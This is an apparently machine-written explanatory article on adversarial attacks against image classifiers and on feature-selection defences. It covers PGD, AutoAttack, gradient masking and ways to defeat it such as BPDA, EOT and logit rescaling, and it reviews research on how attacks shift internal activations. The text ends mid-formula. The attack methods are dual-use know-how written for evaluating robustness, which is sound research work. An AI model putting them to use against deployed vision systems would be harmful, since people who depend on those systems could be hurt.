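# Feature selection as a defence against adversarial examples, and how to recognise gradient masking

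## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by an amount too small for most people to notice, so that a neural network that labelled the picture a cat now labels it a dog. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation among the tasks that such attacks can disrupt.

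A classifier turns an image into successive lists of numbers, the activations of its layers, and bases its output on the last list. An adversarial change to the image shifts the numbers in that list. Several research groups have therefore proposed feature selection as a defence. It keeps the activations that some rule marks as reliable and weakens or removes the rest.

Such a defence is harder to judge than to build, because accuracy under attack can rise for two reasons. There may be fewer adversarial examples, or the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which attackers usually follow to find them, may no longer point towards them. The second case is called gradient masking, and an attacker with a better method undoes any accuracy gained from it.

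### The threat model and robust accuracy

A threat model fixes what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. In the version that most of the literature uses, every pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1, may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The permitted images around an original $x$ form the set

$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' \in [0,1]^n : |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

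The ε-ball is the set of images whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Researchers also call it the $\ell_\infty$ ball, after the norm that measures the largest single change, although it is shaped like a cube. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, the $\ell_2$ norm.

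An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose in advance. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence; a black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Researchers normally test defences against white-box attackers, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

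Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more: the model $f$ must give the correct label $y_i$ on every image in the ball around the test image $x_i$. For $N$ test images,

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'\in B(x_i,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i],$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single bad point anywhere in the ball turns the whole term to 0. Since a larger ball contains every smaller one, $R$ can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

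Computing this minimum by checking every image in the ball is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and at a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 integer levels, giving roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images. An attack searches a tiny part of the ball and returns one point. If the model misclassifies that point, the image is not robust, but if the model classifies it correctly, the ball may still contain another point that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

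Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows this rule, taking the worst result for each image among the clean prediction and four attacks. Averaging over the attacks would be wrong, because a real attacker needs only one that works. A lower bound requires a proof. Randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin describe, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. One can then use the vote shares to derive an $\ell_2$ radius within which that answer holds with high probability.

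### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

A classifier outputs one score per class, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. Training uses the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases.

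The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this once. It treats the loss as a straight line near $x$. Under a limit on each separate pixel, the best move on a straight line is to push every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

Under this linear estimate, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Because the sum has 3,072 entries, changing each value by 3% can raise the loss a lot. The estimate can be inaccurate, though, because a network's loss can curve sharply within the ball.

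Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\right).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each value separately. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. With steps of 2/255, it reaches the edge after four moves in one direction, and the projection cancels any further move in that direction. PGD often starts from a random point in the ball. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses a step of ε/10, so PGD-20 can travel 2ε in total, enough to cross the ball from one face to the opposite one.

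Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation δ plus a constant times

$$g(x+\delta)=\max\left(\max_{j\ne t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and κ sets how far it must lead before the search stops caring about a larger lead. The untargeted counterpart lowers the margin $m=z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j$, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, and the model errs as soon as $m$ drops below zero. Attackers often put this loss into the PGD loop in place of cross-entropy. The difference matters for confident models. Cross-entropy has the gradient $p_j-y_j$ with respect to each logit, with $y_j$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and this shrinks towards zero as the model becomes surer. The margin has gradient 1 for the correct class and −1 for the rival, however sure the model is.

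PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack leave the tester with settings to choose, and a careless choice makes a defence look good. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of that freedom by running four attacks with fixed settings. *LipShiFT* (2025) gives a compact description of them:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy without a hand-picked step size; the algorithm adjusts the step as the search goes on.
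- APGD-DLR runs the same search on the "difference of logits ratio", which divides the margin by the distance between the largest and the third-largest logit.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the image falls if that perturbation fits within the budget.
- Square is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, keeps the ones that help, and needs only the model's output scores.

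The division in the DLR loss makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. Square addresses a different weakness, because it searches without gradients and so bad gradients can't affect it.

Researchers sometimes leave out some of AutoAttack's attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to threaten the models under test and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracy figures are about half a point above the public ones. Even the full set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In late 2020 RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack, listed its top model at 65.87% instead of AutoAttack's 65.88%, because the model's developers had found a slightly stronger attack. The *RobustBench*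 paper therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a particular defence and aimed at its weakest part.

There are two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own model and uses them against the target. This works surprisingly often because separately trained networks share weaknesses. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different inputs and learns from its outputs. Yan and Yin distinguish score-based queries, where the target returns its confidence for each class, from decision-based queries, where it returns only a label. A black-box attacker has less information than a white-box attacker and should do worse, so if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

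### Adversarial training and the present gap

The most widely used defence puts the attack into the training loop. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the problem the attacker solves, and in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. New examples have to be generated at every update, because the weights change and the old examples stop being the worst ones. Ten PGD steps need about ten extra forward and backward passes per update, so the method takes a lot of compute.

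Adversarial training also works. RobustBench's late-2020 list includes a network with ordinary training that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Every adversarially trained model near the top of that list still classified more than half of the images correctly under the attack. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and robust accuracy remains far below it. The difference between the two is the clean-robust gap.

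Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026. The best entries on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all use MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks proposed in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Outside the leaderboard, the conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its own evaluation of a large vision transformer.

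| Test set and budget | Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 | 18.3 | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 20.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 30.4 | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 | 16.7 | Bunzel |
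| CIFAR-10, 8/255, late 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.2 | RobustBench |

There is some doubt about which model leads on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, ranks the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first. This is the same network without MeanSparse, and Amini and colleagues measured its accuracy at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust. With either model, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is 18 to 20 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

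These networks are very large. The 2021 work on feature selection started from a much smaller one, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with about 85% clean accuracy and about 47% under PGD-20. That baseline is no longer state of the art, but it is still the right comparison for add-ons tested on a ResNet-18. More recent figures for the closely related PreActResNet-18 are similar. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives 46.95% under AutoAttack after PGD training at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing among ten classes would yield 10%.

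The gap between clean and robust accuracy is a poor target on its own. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has no gap, but its clean and robust accuracy are both only 10%. Both accuracies can also improve without narrowing the gap. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on varying mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and synthetic ones from a diffusion model (a network that generates images). With real images only, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under PGD-40. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. Both accuracies rose by about 17 points, and the gap stayed between 20 and 21 points.

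The gap also leaves out the clean accuracy lost in making a model robust, because it is measured from the robust model's own clean accuracy. Bunzel compares 96 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, and finds that the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower on average. For the 41 models compared with a network of exactly the same architecture, the difference is 7.9 points.

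### Gradient masking and its three forms

Every attack in the white-box toolkit except Square follows a gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) define gradient masking as a white-box attack estimating the model's gradient incorrectly, which makes the model seem more robust than it is. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack doesn't find them. Gradient masking is also commonly called "obfuscated gradients". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sort its causes into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

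Shattered gradients come from an operation that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attacker learns nothing from it. The standard way around this is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real rounding step on the forward pass, so the model's output is exact, but on the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the attacker can use the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

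Feature selection can cause the same problem, because a hard decision to keep or drop an activation is also a step function. MeanSparse, for example, replaces any activation within a set distance of its channel's average with that average, so the derivative is zero within that range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks the gradient. They also report that it helps against black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack with knowledge of the operators and their averages lowers robust accuracy only slightly. These results are decent evidence of a real effect, but the 1.57 points that MeanSparse adds on CIFAR-10 are less certain than the 73.71% baseline, which came from adversarial training without any such operator.

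Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, for instance a random resizing of each image or a random choice of activations to drop. The attacker computes a gradient for one draw, and the model then classifies with another. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the draws out. With $\tau$ standing for the random operation, the attacker follows

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L(f(\tau(x)),y)\right]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(\tau_j(x)),y),$$

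which costs $k$ times as much computation per step. An attacker who uses too few draws gets a noisy direction and an inflated estimate of robustness.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when the chain rule multiplies many factors. If a defence refines its input through fifty internal steps, each with a derivative of 0.5, it scales the gradient by about $10^{-15}$; with a derivative of 2, the factor is about $10^{15}$. Neither BPDA nor EOT is always the right fix. An attacker can rewrite the long computation in an equivalent form with better gradients, or use BPDA to replace it with a shorter approximation. Sometimes the loss causes the problem, and changing it is enough.

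*RobustBench* excludes the models on which AutoAttack would be least reliable: classifiers that have zero gradients almost everywhere, are randomised, or run an optimisation loop at prediction time. A defence that selects features separately for each test image can easily fall under one of these exclusions, so the leaderboard may have no independent robust accuracy figure for it.

### How confidence alone can hide the gradient

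Large logits can make gradients vanish even without an elaborate defence. For example, a two-class model might give an image's correct class a logit of 200 and the wrong class a logit of 0. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, which leaves $e^0=1$ for the correct class and $e^{-200}\approx1.4\times10^{-87}$ for the wrong one. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the wrong class's probability as exactly 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1.

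The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the true label, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). The chain rule multiplies the earlier layers' derivatives by these zeros, so the gradient at every pixel is also zero. PGD's update uses the sign of this gradient, which is zero too, so PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes, and the test counts the image as robust.

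Dividing all logits by 100 reduces the margin to 2. The probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119, and the gradient with respect to the logits becomes (−0.119, 0.119), so PGD moves again. Dividing by a positive constant cannot change which logit is largest, so the model gives every possible image the same label as before. Its clean accuracy, adversarial examples and true robust accuracy are unchanged, but its measured robust accuracy may fall sharply. Conversely, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 may greatly increase the robust accuracy measured by a plain PGD test without making the model more robust.

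Mahmood and colleagues encountered this by accident in undefended classifiers that they had trained to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned election ballots, an easy task on which networks become extremely confident. One image gave their ResNet-20 logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98, so the wrong class's probability was computed as zero and the gradient vanished. The exact probability, about $3\times10^{-43}$, can be stored as a 32-bit number at reduced precision, but many processors round such values to zero for speed. A similar-looking image with a margin of about 37 kept a usable gradient. On a ResNet-20 that they had trained only on clear bubbles, all 1,000 clear test images had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. They add that starting from a random point does not reliably fix this, because the gradient can be zero there too.

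Changing the attack's loss showed how large the error was. For a ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks included, APGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. It was still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can repaint the image completely. Diagnostic tests for masking are based on impossible results like these. Mahmood and colleagues then used only the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the plain margin, because the full loss needs a third-largest logit and there were only two classes. Robust accuracy fell to 0 at every budget they tried, from 4/255 up.

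The result was different for the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles. When the attack used the cross-entropy loss, the model's accuracy stayed at 100% at every budget, even 255/255, which allows any change to any pixel, so its gradients were masked. With the margin loss, accuracy was still 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, and fell to 0 at 255/255. Masked gradients invalidate a robustness measurement, but they don't show whether the model is robust, and only a stronger attack can determine that.

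## What an attack does to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18

On a CIFAR-10 image, the last residual block of a ResNet-18 outputs 512 channels, each a 4 × 4 grid of non-negative numbers. The network averages each grid to one activation. It then makes its final decision with a linear classifier, which computes a separate weighted sum of the 512 activations for each class, so one can calculate exactly how much each activation contributed to a wrong label. Two research groups measured these activations in 2021, and both based a feature-selection defence on what they found.

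### The margin as a sum over channels

Let $h_k$ be the activation of channel $k$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight for class $j$. The logit of class $j$ is $z_j=\sum_k w_{jk}h_k+b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant bias. Subtracting the logit of a rival class $r$ from that of the true class $y$ gives the margin between them:

$$m_r=z_y-z_r=\sum_k d_k h_k+(b_y-b_r),\qquad d_k=w_{yk}-w_{rk}.$$

If the attack changes each activation by $\Delta h_k$, the biases cancel and the margin changes by

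$$\Delta m_r=\sum_k d_k\,\Delta h_k.$$

A channel favours the true class over this rival if $d_k$ is positive, and the rival if $d_k$ is negative. The attacker can shrink the margin by lowering activations that favour the true class or raising those that favour the rival. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, and the attack succeeds as soon as the margin over any one of them drops below zero.

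Suppose a network had only five channels, two classes and no biases, and an attacker changed a picture of a cat as follows.

| Channel | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | $d_k$ | Clean activation | Attacked activation | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.04 |
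| 4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.84 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.91 |

The margin of cat over dog is 2.01 on the clean image and −0.25 on the attacked one, so the label changes. Channels 4 and 5, which hardly respond to the clean image, account for 1.75 of the 2.26 points lost, and the drop in channels 1 and 2 accounts for 0.47. Feature selection aims to correct labels by removing channels like 4 and 5. If a defence set those two channels to zero, the margin on this attacked image would be 1.74 and the network would classify it as "cat" again.

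The total activation in the example also rises, from 4.2 to 5.1. One reason to expect this in real networks is that an attacker can lower an activation only to zero, and most channels are already close to zero on any given image. Nothing in the last layer limits how far an activation can rise.

### Larger and more evenly spread activations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 (an older convolutional network without skip connections) on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training. They attacked the test images with PGD-20 and averaged each of the 512 penultimate activations separately over the clean and attacked images. In both normally trained networks, the averages were generally higher for the attacked images. Adversarial training narrowed the difference, mostly by lowering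 the activations on attacked images.

PGD probably exaggerates this effect. It keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and because the cross-entropy gradient is large on a misclassified image, the remaining steps raise the rival class's logit further. An attack that stopped at the decision boundary would need a smaller shift, but Bai and colleagues plotted the activations only for PGD.

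They also counted how many images of a single class activated each channel. A channel counted as active if its activation exceeded 1% of the image's largest activation across the 512 channels. In the normally trained ResNet-18, clean images activated some channels almost always and others rarely. Attacked images activated the rare channels much more often and the common ones somewhat less, which made the counts more even. Adversarial training brought the counts for clean and attacked images closer together, but the channels ranked roughly 350 to 500 by how often clean images activate them remained more active on attacked images. Thresholds of 0.5% and 5% gave the same general pattern.

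Bai and colleagues found similar differences on other data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, attacked images over-activated channels 200 to 500 of a normally trained ResNet-18 and channels 250 to 400 of an adversarially trained one. They also tested a much larger network, ResNet-152, on 5,900 dog pictures from ImageNet, using PGD-30 with a budget of 16/255, twice the SVHN budget. The adversarially trained version again had higher counts on attacked images than on clean ones.

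However, a count at a 1% threshold ignores how strongly a channel activates. A channel at 2% of the maximum on every image gets the highest possible count, though it may hardly affect any logit. Bai and colleagues warn that the threshold depends on each network's activations, so one should compare clean and attacked counts within a network, not across networks.

They call the rarely active channels redundant and less important for the prediction. That is doubtful, because a channel that aeroplanes rarely activate may be one that ships activate all the time. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on where attacked images go. They trained a VGG and a pre-activation ResNet-18, a close relative of the standard one, for 400 epochs. After training this long, the penultimate activations of each class gather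 tightly around the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the ten means point about 96° apart, the widest equal spacing possible for ten directions. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

Su and colleagues then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. Untargeted attacks destroyed both the tight clusters and the regular spacing. But when they gave each image a target class, its activations pointed almost exactly in the direction of that class's mean, so an aeroplane attacked with the target "ship" had roughly the activations of a ship.

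This suggests a simpler explanation for the even counts. An untargeted attack may make the network label some aeroplanes "ship" and others "bird". Each image may activate the usual channels for its new label, but the total over all the images looks even because it combines the channels of several classes. Bai and colleagues pooled the images of each class without separating them by wrong label, so we can't tell from their counts whether this happened or the attack switched on channels that no class needs.

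### Sorting the channels by classifier weight

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ranked the channels in a way closer to the margin formula. They defined a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the channel's activation, which at the penultimate layer is the classifier weight $w_{yk}$. Channels with a positive weight are positively relevant, and the rest are negatively relevant. For each class of CIFAR-10, they sorted the 512 channels from highest weight to lowest, averaged the activations over the class's test images, and divided the averages by their maximum. The resulting curves show the pattern of activation across channels but not its absolute size.

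In a normally trained ResNet-18 (0% accuracy under PGD-20), clean images activated the positively relevant channels strongly and often, while attacked images amplified the negatively relevant ones. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (46.6% robust accuracy), activations for clean and attacked images were much more similar. About 150 channels between the 350th and the 512th were still far more active on attacked images, and their negative weights lowered the true class's logit. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also reports that attacks under-activate the positively relevant channels and that adversarial training partly reverses both changes.

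The range 350 to 512 resembles the range that Bai and colleagues reported, but the two groups ranked the channels by different quantities. A channel ranked 400th by one group may be ranked 90th by the other, so the similar ranges are not evidence that both groups found the same channels.

Relevance to a single class is also only a rough guide to the margin, which depends on the difference between two classes' weights. Channel 3 in the example above has a positive weight for cat, so it counts as positively relevant, but its weight for dog is larger, so raising it helps the attacker. The sign of a weight can also change without affecting any prediction. Adding the same number to a channel's weights for all ten classes would move every logit equally, but could turn a negative weight positive. Ordinary training with weight decay should keep the average of the ten weights near zero. A negative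 weight then means that the channel adds less to this class's logit than to the average class's, which is informative but doesn't identify the rival class that the attack will use.

Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 69.0% for automobiles, 25.5% for deer and 16.7% for cats. For automobiles, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues took this as a hint that aligning activations with relevance would improve robustness.

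Another explanation fits the cat results equally well. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and four legs, so a cat picture strongly activates channels that support both classes. These channels add little to the margin between the two, because their weights for both classes are similar and $d_k$ is small. Cats would then be easy to attack because they resemble another of the ten classes, and the poor match between activation and weight would result from the same resemblance. Consistent with this, the true class was among the top two for 71.7% of all test images under PGD-20, so in nearly half of the cases where the attack succeeded, the true class had dropped only to second place.

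### Aligned activations and robust accuracy

All of these curves are averages. If an attack raises a channel by 1 on half of the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average doesn't change, even though the channel may have determined the predicted label for every image. The averages also describe an attack on one fixed network, and a defence that suppresses channels gives the attacker a different network to attack.

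In the five-channel example, the clean margin is 2.25 with channels 4 and 5 permanently set to zero. An attacker who knows this gains nothing from those channels and will target the other three. Activations of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6 in channels 1 to 3 would give a margin of −0.06. The seventeen layers before the classifier determine whether any image within the budget produces those activations, and a plot of the old attack doesn't show whether such an image exists.

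Some evidence suggests that closing the gap is not enough to make a network robust. Bai and colleagues' defence, which reweights channels during training, brings the counts for clean and attacked images closer together. But when Yan and colleagues later attacked it with a loss aimed at its added component, they measured slightly lower robust accuracy than for plain adversarial training. They also say they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting channels helps in their own defence. Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks place clean and attacked training images around the same class means, though with more spread than in a normally trained network. But adversarially trained ResNet-18s still misclassify about half of the attacked test images at this budget, so the alignment on training images does not carry over to new ones.

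### How the shift grows from layer to layer

A pixel change of at most 3% becomes a change of class by the penultimate layer, so the network must amplify it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes this amplification as gradual, with activations appearing in irrelevant parts of the image. It also notes that the noise is hard to compare between networks with different architectures or training methods. Layers also differ in size and scale, so later studies had to choose a measure that compares them fairly.

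*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images by their nearest neighbours at successive layers and found that accuracy fell with depth. Su and colleagues instead compared each image with the class means. In normally trained networks, choosing the nearest mean at an early layer still classified a significant share of attacked images correctly, even though the network's final prediction was wrong. This doesn't make the early layer a defence, because the attack targeted the final output, not this simpler classifier.

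In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) mapped clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images together for each layer using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours close. They counted an attacked image and its clean original as an overlapping pair if the attacked image lay closer to the original than any clean image of another class did. The share of overlapping pairs ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attack had no visible effect.

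They tested two undefended networks with APGD on cross-entropy. The first, WideResNet-28-10, has 28 convolutional layers, most of them in three groups of four residual blocks. At a budget of 8/255, the overlap stayed near 1 in the first layers and was almost zero after the first block of the last group. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it fell to almost zero one block later. The second network, DENSER, came from an evolutionary search and has ten convolutional layers. At 8/255, its overlap dropped sharply at one early convolution, returned to nearly 1, and then fell to zero at the last convolution.

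The recovery in DENSER is odd if the shift only grows from layer to layer. The network may have filtered out part of the change, or the map may have distorted the distances, as t-SNE often does. Valentim and colleagues had only one pre-trained model of each architecture, and they report that attempts to retrain the WideResNet did not reproduce its results, so where the drop occurs is weak evidence about networks in general. The evidence is stronger that overlap is high in early layers and low in late ones, because they also cite a 2022 study by Cianfarani and colleagues that found the same trend in undefended networks with a different similarity measure.

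Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth directly. With $z_k(x)$ for the output of layer $k$ and $D_k$ for its number of entries, they computed the mean squared change at each layer and its ratio from one layer to the next:

$$d_k=\frac{\lVert z_k(x')-z_k(x)\rVert_2^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k+\varepsilon_A}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the size of a change, not the weight difference used earlier, and $\varepsilon_A$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Growth counts as unusual when $A_k$ exceeds a limit, which was set for each layer from the values recorded under harmless transformations of the image. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one ratio exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios for an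 attacked image.

The last figure makes the growth look more sudden than it is, because the ratios multiply through the network rather than add. If four steps have ratios of 2, 2, 2 and 14, the last is 70% of the sum, but the other three still multiply the squared change by 8. Without them, the total growth would be 14-fold instead of 112-fold. Yun and colleagues wanted to detect attacked images, and one unusually large jump is enough for that. A defence that removed only the largest jump would leave the growth from the other steps in place.

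### Vision transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, but several of today's strongest models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds a vector called the class token, which collects information from all the patches and is usually the input to the classifier.

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed the class token through the 12 layers of a ViT-B on 500 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images. The cosine similarity within each pair was high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11. They also ranked neurons by activation times gradient and listed the top 2% for each image. In the late layers, 60–70% of the neurons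 on the attacked image's list were missing from the clean image's list, though this share fell again at the very end. The change appeared earlier in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks.

The sharp drop at the end is partly a product of the method. Islam and colleagues searched for a small change that makes the class token's final vector match that of a different image, rather than using PGD on the classification loss. In their experiments, one condition for stopping early is a similarity of 0.97. The attack is therefore designed to produce a large difference from the clean image in the last layers. The more informative result is that the change has little effect on the first three layers.

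The direction of the shift may also differ. Large transformers often have a few "massive" activations, orders of magnitude larger than the others. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) compared the largest activation in each layer on clean and attacked images. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used pre-trained vision transformers, the attacks greatly reduced the massive activations, whereas Bai and colleagues had found higher activations under attack. The comparison isn't exact, because *Robustness Tokens* measured the maximum over each layer and Bai and colleagues measured the average per channel, but it shows that attacks don't always make activations larger.

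Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer, ViT Tiny, to zero. Consistency, which they define as the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong, fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random activations instead left it at 38.75%. They argue that a very large activation keeps a network's internal state far from the points at which its neurons switch on or off, so small changes have simpler effects. During training, large activations and robustness also appeared together in a ResNet-18.

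This is compatible with the margin formula, where only $\Delta h_k$ enters the change in the margin, so a large activation does no harm under attack if it stays the same. A rule that suppresses activations just because they are large could therefore remove some of the most stable ones. The size of the effect in ViT Tiny is less certain. Zeroing the same four activations also reduced clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so some of the lost consistency may come from general damage to the network.

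## Why some features move and others hold

Feature selection can work only if a network can classify most images using features that an attacker cannot move far enough to matter. The shifts in ResNet-18 don't settle whether it can, because they show which activations changed under one attack but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what a feature is: a single activation, a direction across many activations, or a small component in the weights of every neuron. Masking activations one at a time makes much more sense under some of these explanations than others.

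### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, two averages describe it:

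$$\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,],\qquad \gamma(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

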